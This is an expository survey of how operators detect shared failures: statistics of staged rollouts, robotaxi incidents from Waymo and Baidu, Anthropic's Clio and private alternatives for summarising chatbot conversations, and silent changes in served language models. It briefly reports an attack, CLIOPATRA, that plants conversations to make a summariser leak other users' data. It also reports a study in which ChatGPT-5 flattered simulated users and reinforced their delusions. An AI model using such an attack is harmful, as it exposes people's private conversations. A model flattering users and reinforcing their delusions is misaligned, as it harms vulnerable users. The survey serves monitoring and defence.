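Operators directly control one common cause, the software update. In a *staged rollout*, they release a change to a small part of the fleet first, so a fault that disables every updated robot stops, for example, 50 robots instead of 1,000. The rollout also creates a controlled experiment. If the operator chooses the first robots at random, the updated and unchanged robots face the same weather on the same days, so the difference between their averages reflects the update plus chance.

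With m updated robots and N − m unchanged ones, the variance of that difference is

$$\sigma^2\,(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{N-m}\right)$$

Comparing updated robots with the rest of the fleet on the same day cancels the noise they share, so the correlation that made the fleet average less precise slightly improves the precision of this comparison. Suppose an update raises every updated robot's daily z-score by 0.3, in a fleet of 1,000 with r = 0.01. Updating 74 robots and comparing them with the other 926 would detect the effect in one day with 80% power. Updating all 1,000 and comparing them with the previous day would detect it only 65% of the time, assuming the two days' noise is independent. A change in the weather could also produce the same alarm.

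For this to work, robots have to be randomly selected one by one. Operators may find it easier to update whole cities, but that creates the same problem education researchers face when they assign whole seminar groups to a teaching method. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* multiplies the required sample by the same design effect and reports that most correlations within groups are between 0 and 0.20. If 100 updated robots make up two whole cities, with a correlation of r = 0.05 within each city, they provide only as much evidence as 29 independent robots. If they all work in one city, the operator can't separate the effect of the update from whatever else happened there that week.

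Rare faults usually need a much larger first stage than a change in the average does. If a new fault strikes with probability q on each robot-day, the chance of seeing it at least once in M robot-days is

$$1 - (1-q)^M$$

For this to reach 95%, M has to be about 3/q. The table gives the figures for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 robot-days, which would affect about one robot a day after a full release.

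| Robots in the first stage | Chance of seeing the fault in one day | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 300 |
| 50 | 5% | 60 |
| 200 | 18% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 |

A first stage of 50 robots running for one day will therefore almost certainly miss this fault. A single occurrence is enough to detect the fault only if it is unmistakably new. If the old software already caused the same failure once in 1,000 robot-days and the update doubles that rate, detecting the increase with 80% power takes roughly 9,000 robot-days, even if the operator knows the old rate exactly.

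Waiting longer can make up for a small stage only if every robot is equally likely to show the fault. Suppose the update fails only on one type of camera, which ten of the 1,000 robots have. A random stage of 50 robots has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and running it for a year won't change that. A 95% chance requires about 260 robots. The operator can do much better by deliberately including a few robots with each known camera type, though this doesn't help with differences nobody has recorded.

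The same applies to conditions that all the robots share. Three thousand robot-days in one dry week provide no evidence about how the update behaves in snow. A small stage also can't reveal a fault that depends on the number of updated robots, such as a new version that overloads a central server once the whole fleet uses it. Operators can reduce these risks by enlarging the release in several steps and keeping a small random group on the old version until the updated robots have worked in a wider range of conditions.

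## Driverless-car fleets that failed together (2025–2026)

Driverless taxis provide the best public record of robots failing together. Most of that record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and each report counts as a recall, even when Waymo fixes every car with a software update and takes none off the road.

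In the 2025 and 2026 cases, the cars shared a faulty software release, failed infrastructure, or a road condition that their software handled badly. These causes overlap, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, and a lost connection stops a car only if its software responds by stopping. The distinction still matters for monitoring, because a pooled detector can warn an operator only if some cars fail before the rest.

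### A software release and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did so until a software update changed their behavior. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

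The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after that first known case. Nobody was hit, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations.

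So pooled evidence did help to find this fault, because the rise in the rate prompted the analysis. Citations would have been too rare to reveal it quickly in a staged rollout, though. Twelve citations in 51 days is about one per 13,000 car-days, assuming that every car drove every day, so a first stage of 150 cars would have needed about 260 days for a 95% chance of even one. However, the software must have recognised each bus in order to stop for it, so the cars could have logged every time they moved off with the stop arm still out, which presumably happened much more often than citations.

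Outsiders were also counting violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, but according to The Washington Times (2025), Austin officials reported at least three incidents after the rollout had finished.

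At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. A count of passed buses would have mixed this case with those caused by the autumn's software fault, although the two problems need different repairs. To tell them apart, an operator would need to record whether a remote worker had intervened, much as a root-cause search needs records of the weather and the camera model.

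### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). The outage disabled traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

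The scale of the stoppages took months to emerge. In January, Waymo told California's utilities regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars. The figure seems more likely to count stoppages, with some cars stopping several times, because 1,500 cars would be about half of the 3,067 in the school-bus recall, which covered every city. SFCTA also lists 63 cars that people had to retrieve, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked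 on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

This failure was not simultaneous. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reports, and that requests for help built up as it continued into the evening. If requests arrive at a rate λ and remote staff can answer them at a rate μ, then once λ exceeds μ the backlog and the wait after t minutes are

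$$\text{backlog} = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad \text{wait} = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

Suppose 40 assistants can each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 20 a minute. If it sent 50 a minute, 600 requests would be waiting after an hour, and a new one would wait 15 minutes. But a rise from 20 to 30, which the assistants could still handle, is already more than two standard deviations above the normal count. A monitor on the fleet's total would detect that rise within a few minutes, but no single car could, because one request at a dark traffic light is ordinary.

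The real numbers are not public, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car. A warning would also have been useless without a plan to respond, such as parking some cars early.

Waymo's remedy sends pooled information back to the cars. A car at a dark junction can't tell whether one light is broken or the whole city has lost power, but the company can. Within days, Waymo was rolling out updates that give the cars information about regional outages. By March, according to Wang, Jain said that cars that receive such a message don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights.

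### The Fourth of July

Waymo's cars got stuck again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, after fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, crowds were leaving all at once, and many people lost mobile service. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power, and *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that clearing them took several hours. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and referred to "several" affected vehicles.

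Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help. He put the number of remote assistants at a few dozen, too few to free 100 stuck cars at once. The traffic jam caused the same kind of queue for remote help that dark traffic lights caused in December.

An early warning should have been easier here than in December because the date of the fireworks was public and batteries drain gradually. An operator that tracked just the average speed and remaining charge of its cars in the Presidio could have stopped sending more cars there and withdrawn those with low batteries while traffic was still moving. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has since asked the state for standards that cover major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi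 rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Wuhan, where the cars stopped together

On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. More than 100 cars stopped, and traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number as at least 100 and notes that police reported no injuries.

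The only official cause is a preliminary finding of "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, attributes the failure to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped each car where it was. The column reports 80 to 100 stopped cars and several rear-end collisions. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the back seat brought help. Baidu suspended the service the next day, and it was still suspended 100 days later.

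If the column is right, this was a sudden shock of the kind the beta-factor model describes, and no pooled detector could have predicted it from the cars' behaviour. An aggregator could have detected within seconds that the cars had stopped reporting, but it probably could not have sent them instructions over the failed connection.

The protection has to be built into the car itself. According to the same column, a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires an automated driving system to control the car sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that can pull over without help still interrupts the journey, but it doesn't leave a passenger in a live traffic lane.

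### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from places where they might encounter flooded higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

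An input-drift detector might have added little, because the car had already detected the water and the software responded wrongly. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before Waymo identified it. A fleet operator could look for such weaknesses by collecting every case in which a car detects deep water, along with what the car did next. An engineer who reviewed a few dozen of these cases might have noticed that cars on fast roads slowed down but never stopped.

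The construction-zone failures came in clusters. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. A safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

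A single entry into a closed ramp can't show statistically whether the rate has risen, but it was enough to justify a search for the cause, as one flooded road was, because no safe driver enters a closed ramp. Within each cluster, whether the first event gave enough warning depends on timing. An alert from the first of the five cars in Phoenix could have diverted the other four if they arrived some minutes apart, but not if they arrived together.

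Events within a cluster are also correlated, so these 13 entries on three dates provide less evidence about how often closures confuse the software than 13 entries at unrelated sites would.

Waymo installed new software on every car between 16 and 29 June. The software recognized construction zones better, prioritized them over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and that the restart was still under way in late July.

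On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The DMV stressed that these incidents happened after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

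### What crash reports count

Regulators also pool evidence across companies. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The order, which NHTSA revised in 2025, applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash meets a threshold for injury or damage. NHTSA publishes the reports in a common format. If ten companies each had one crash with the same kind of trailer, the pooled reports could reveal a pattern that each company might miss in its own data.

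Most of the failures described here would never appear in that file. The cars that passed school buses hit nobody, the cars in the closed freeway lanes hit nothing, and a stalled taxi that delays an ambulance is not a crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and crash description confidential, though an analyst would often need these to trace a shared cause.

The crash reports don't include the distance each fleet has driven, so a rise in crashes may only mean that the cars drove more. Suppose a company has 4 crashes in one quarter and 12 in the next. If the crash rate has not changed and the cars drove the same distance in both quarters, each of the 16 crashes is equally likely to fall in either. The chance of 12 or more in the second quarter is then 3.8%, low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. If the cars instead drove 10 million miles in the first quarter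 and 15 million in the second, each crash has a 60% chance of falling in the second quarter, and the chance of 12 or more rises to 17%, too high to raise an alarm. Growth like this is realistic, as Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 3,871 by the following summer.

Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure for specific faults, though they are the natural one for crashes in general. The faulty school-bus release went out around the start of the school year, so violations per mile would have risen even with unchanged software, because the cars met more buses. The right denominator for these violations is the number of stopped school buses the cars met, and for the freeway failures it is the number of closures. Waymo could probably calculate both from its logs, but outsiders can't.

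A fleet prone to common-cause failures can also have excellent per-mile averages. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over its driverless miles with riders. Those figures may well be right, but the December power cut would hardly have changed them, because its harm consisted of blocked roads on one evening.

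### Does a fleet learn from one car's mistake?

Operators have a strong argument for shared software. Other drivers learn almost nothing when a human driver misjudges a flooded road, but Waymo restricted a whole fleet on the day one empty car made that mistake. When Waymo announced its school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers and promised to keep analysing performance and making fixes (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

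The recall reports allow a check on how fast this learning is:

| Fault | First known event | First restriction or update | Software fix on every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 44 days | 56 days |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 9 days or more | 79 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | same day | still in development after 16 days |

Operators can impose restrictions very quickly because they can tell cars to avoid a place without understanding why the cars fail there. Austin's school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo's recall report lists only the software fix. That fix took 12 days to spread because Waymo released it in stages, which left some cars with the old fault for longer. The last related citation came on 14 November, three days before the rollout finished.

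A repair also covers only what the engineers understood about the mistake. After the April events in Phoenix, Waymo worked on how its cars receive information about freeway closures and respond to them. In May, cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between cones, and in November three more entered a closure after the software fix. The system that delivers repairs can also spread faults to every car, as it did with the August school-bus release. On this evidence, the operators are right that a fleet can react to one error faster than any group of human drivers could, but the reaction is most reliable when it keeps cars away from the situations where the error occurs.

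The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective actions work. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry, preferably at unrelated sites. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without putting driverless cars near road crews.

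## Summarising millions of conversations with one model (2024–2026)

Operators of a robot fleet have to collect evidence from scattered machines, whereas every conversation with an AI assistant already passes through the provider's servers. The provider still has difficulty combining this evidence. Users tell chatbots private things, so most employees are not allowed to read the conversations, and they could read only a tiny fraction of the millions of messages sent each day anyway. Some patterns also appear only across accounts. For example, a request for search-engine keywords is harmless on its own but may be part of a spam operation if a large number of accounts make it.

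Providers now use language models to read users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Claude summarise these conversations and normally shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of them. Most later work starts from this system. It was built to describe what people use an assistant for, and detecting a change in that use is harder.

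### How Clio turns conversations into topics

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in six steps:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for and in which language. The answers are called *facets*. An open answer can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code computes simple facets, such as the number of turns.
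2. An embedding model converts each open answer into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the answers into k clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude names and describes each remaining cluster. It gets 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart.
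5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
6. Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still. An analyst can start from a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a provider could easily afford to run it every day.

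Anthropic tested its Clio pipeline on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right, a lower score that Anthropic attributes partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and found 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations in which Claude left out some of the user's requests.

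A prompted model rated the privacy of text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The result for cluster descriptions may rest on few examples. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size assumed in the cost estimate, 5,000 conversations make only 50 clusters, and finding no scores of 1 or 2 among 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

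### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised employees can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it.

One such run turned up a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

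These were sparse shifts, in the terms used for the robot examples, and an average over all traffic would have hidden them. Clustering groups the few affected conversations so that an analyst can notice them without knowing what to look for, which makes Clio useful when a provider expects trouble but can't say what kind. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Before the US elections that year, Claude picked out conversations related to politics, and staff then reviewed the clusters for unexpected harms. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy forbids.

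Clio can also expose errors in other detectors. Anthropic's safety classifiers flag harmful conversations, and Claude separately scored a sample of 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were. Across clusters, the two measures correlated at 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

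These successes don't establish a miss rate, because nobody knows how many problems the same runs overlooked. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Urania's formal guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on Claude following its instructions, and a future model might follow them less well. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore built URANIA, a similar pipeline with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output.

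Urania first runs a private version of k-means, which releases only noisy cluster centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common. Finally, a language model writes a description from those keywords alone, so the description can't reveal more about the conversations than the keywords do.

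The privacy losses of the stages add up:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{centres}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$$

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a non-private, Clio-like pipeline Urania also found. The totals in the table include 1 for building the keyword list from the same data.

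| Total ε | Share of topics found | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% | n/a |
| 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | n/a |
| 5 | 8% | about 300 |

The loss is severe, and even the setting in the last row gives fairly weak protection, because ε = 5 applies to each conversation, not to everything a user sends. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private k-means, which places many centres so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them.

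The surviving descriptions are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private pipeline filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the two sets separately gave each an average below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be more sensitive to the lost detail.

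In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) also tested how much each pipeline leaks. They ran each pipeline 200 independent times on invented conversations, which in half the runs included one about a sensitive medical matter. An attacker then tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private pipeline, where 0.5 is chance. Knop and Liu present this as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but the difference of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.06. The test also used ε = 21, which allows one conversation to make a result more than a billion times as likely. The mathematical guarantee at a lower ε is a much better reason to trust Urania than this experiment.

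### Planted secrets

A more direct way to look for leaks is to plant recognisable strings, called canaries, and search for them in the published text. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 conversations, each with a 60% chance of containing a canary such as a made-up email address. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

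Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and ran a filter that removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns. No canaries got through, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test was an easy one because the filter's rules included patterns that matched the canaries. A filter like that would miss a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village". Mehta tested the two defences only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

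Clio's descriptions paraphrase instead of quoting, which should make them much safer than the summaries that leaked, but they are not immune to attack. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) cites an attack called CLIOPATRA, in which an adversary inserts conversations designed to make a Clio-like system disclose information from another person's conversations.

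### Comparing one month with the next

Clio's interface can show how a cluster's make-up has changed over time, and an analyst may well notice a trend. Testing for a shift requires, among other things, categories that stay the same, but k-means draws new boundaries each time it runs on new data. One month's cluster for debugging code might become two the next month, and each would look like a new topic even though users were asking for the same help.

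In Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, an operator first chooses a fixed list of concepts, such as "long wait" and "friendly staff" for restaurant reviews, using public or separate data. The system then spreads each record's weight, at most 1 in total, over up to three concepts, sums the weights for each concept, and adds noise to the totals. The noisy totals of the leading concepts form a *semantic plan*, and the language model writes the summary from this plan alone. The system can also limit each user's total weight to protect users who contribute many records.

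Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, mostly releasing the top ten concepts. With noise added to every total, the plans kept most of the weight of the true top ten. But when Razeghi planted a small number of records about an artificial theme, the theme rarely appeared in the plan. A concept missing from a plan may therefore still have been mentioned in some records.

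An operator monitoring for change could drop the limit of ten and test every total, because the privacy guarantee covers the whole list when the system adds noise to every total. With ε = 1 for each record, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 records per concept, but each new release would use up more of the privacy budget.

Providers have also begun to use fixed categories. For its January 2026 report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic asked the same questions about every conversation in a sample from November 2025, including how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. Google runs a more private version for its Recorder app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes the underlying design, which processes data from many devices inside secure hardware. According to *Toward provably private insights into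 AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), users who opt in send encrypted transcripts, a small language model inside that hardware sorts them into topics, and Google receives only noisy counts, with ε = 1 for each user.

### When the measuring model changes

Fixed categories don't help if the model that applies them changes. Tamkin and colleagues plan to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, which should improve its privacy safeguards but could also make conversations appear to shift when they haven't.

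Suppose 2% of conversations are about tax. The summarising model recognises 94% of these and wrongly assigns 1% of all other conversations to the topic. The measured share is

$$0.94 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 98\% = 2.86\%$$

If a new model wrongly assigns 1.5% of the others, the measured share rises to 3.35%. With 100,000 conversations before and after, the increase is more than six standard errors, although users have changed nothing. To prevent this, a provider can run both models on the same conversations for a while and measure the difference. It can also keep a set of invented conversations with known topics, like the one used to validate Clio, and run every new model on it.

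The assistant changes too. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) documents how use had changed by February 2026. The November sample came from just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the February sample coincided with the release of Opus 4.6. A difference between them could come from the users, the newer models or the time of year, and two samples aren't enough to separate these causes.

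### An error rate for topics

A provider that tracks 1,000 topics has to correct for multiple tests, as a fleet monitor does. It also has to allow for dependence between conversations, because one busy account can produce dozens of similar ones. Counting accounts instead of conversations would reduce this problem.

Some changes are also routine. Anthropic (2026) finds in a June report that use of Claude follows the working week, so comparing Friday with Saturday would nearly always show a shift. The same report introduces a system that samples conversations every day, whereas each earlier report used a seven-day sample. Occasional samples give little idea of how much ordinary weeks differ, but three months of daily samples provide about 90 values for setting a threshold. Each topic could then have its own CUSUM or e-detector, and e-d-BH could list the topics that had changed.

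None of the papers on Clio, Urania, CanaryBench or DP-SPIN measures a false-alarm rate or detection delay for changes over time. Liu and colleagues leave even the handling of newly arriving conversations as an open problem.

### What a minimum cluster size hides

These systems suppress small clusters, so they can miss new problems, which usually start small. A minimum cluster size can hide a large share of the topics even when it discards few conversations. In Mehta's experiment, it removed 22 of 54 clusters (41%), which contained only about 7% of the canaries and so probably about 7% of the conversations.

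Suppose a provider samples 100,000 conversations a week and publishes only clusters of at least 100. One kind of complaint normally appears five times a week, then doubles every week to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. If the provider already counts this complaint as a fixed category, it can raise an alarm in the second week. Assuming independent conversations, a count of 20 or more where five is normal would occur by chance about once in three million weeks, which remains statistically significant after correcting for 1,000 categories. The complaint can't appear as a published cluster until the fifth week, when it is eight times as common as in the second.

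Until then, the complaints are hidden inside a larger cluster. If k-means groups the second week's 20 complaints with 500 related conversations, they increase the cluster's size by less than its normal weekly variation of about 22. Only about two of the 50 summaries Claude reads from the cluster would mention them, so they are unlikely to affect the cluster's description. Lowering the minimum cluster size would not fix this, because the number of clusters also limits how small a pattern can be and still stand out. Anthropic keeps that number secret because attackers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

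Differential privacy would interfere with detection much less here. If each complaint came from a different user, noise with ε = 1 would typically change the count of 20 by one or two, and the alarm would usually still sound in the second week. For a category chosen in advance, a noisy count detects change better than a thresholded cluster and is easier to justify to users.

But nobody can choose a category for a problem they haven't thought of, so exploratory clustering is still needed. It should preferably take the restricted form that Anthropic's safety staff use, which has no minimum cluster size. Once the staff find a new pattern, they can add it to the fixed list and count it. They could also track the share of conversations that fit no category, which should rise when something unfamiliar appears.

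Even a perfect count of topics would not change if Claude started giving worse answers to the same questions, because it describes only what users ask. Detecting that decline requires questions about results. In the Anthropic Insights system, partners choose the questions, such as how many times Claude corrects itself in a conversation. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking whether the user is frustrated, and describe using a second model to rate the summaries that Recorder produces. The second model should run separately from the one it rates, or a single fault in how the provider serves its models could affect both the answers and the ratings.

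## Silent changes in a served model and how they were found (2023–2026)

A model's answers can get worse when the provider replaces the model, rewrites the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation) or introduces a fault in its servers. Customers who use a model through an API see only its name and its replies, so they have to infer any change from the replies. Providers have also struggled to find such changes, even with access to every server.

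### One name, different behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The drop in GPT-4's score is a poor measure of how much arithmetic ability it had lost. Half of the test numbers were composite, and the June version called about 99% of them all composite, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored nearly 100% on composite numbers alone, which shows that the result of a fixed test can depend heavily on its mix of questions. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Customers could choose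 between the two dated versions, so neither had changed unannounced.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Across the benchmarks, the notable changes came between March and April and between June and July. These jumps look more like the result of new versions than of gradual drift.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change in ChatGPT-5, though the model's name stayed the same. They had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations, and compared their October 2025 results with an August run of the same 14 opening prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio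 was roughly reversed.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a change in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an API name that OpenAI can keep while switching it to a new version of the model.

### August and September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped that summer:

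| Fault | Introduced | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, everywhere by 18 September |
| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected word choice | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | 4–12 September |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. As a result, some users got repeated bad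 answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted in that period.

The corruption fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It did not affect the Amazon or Google services.

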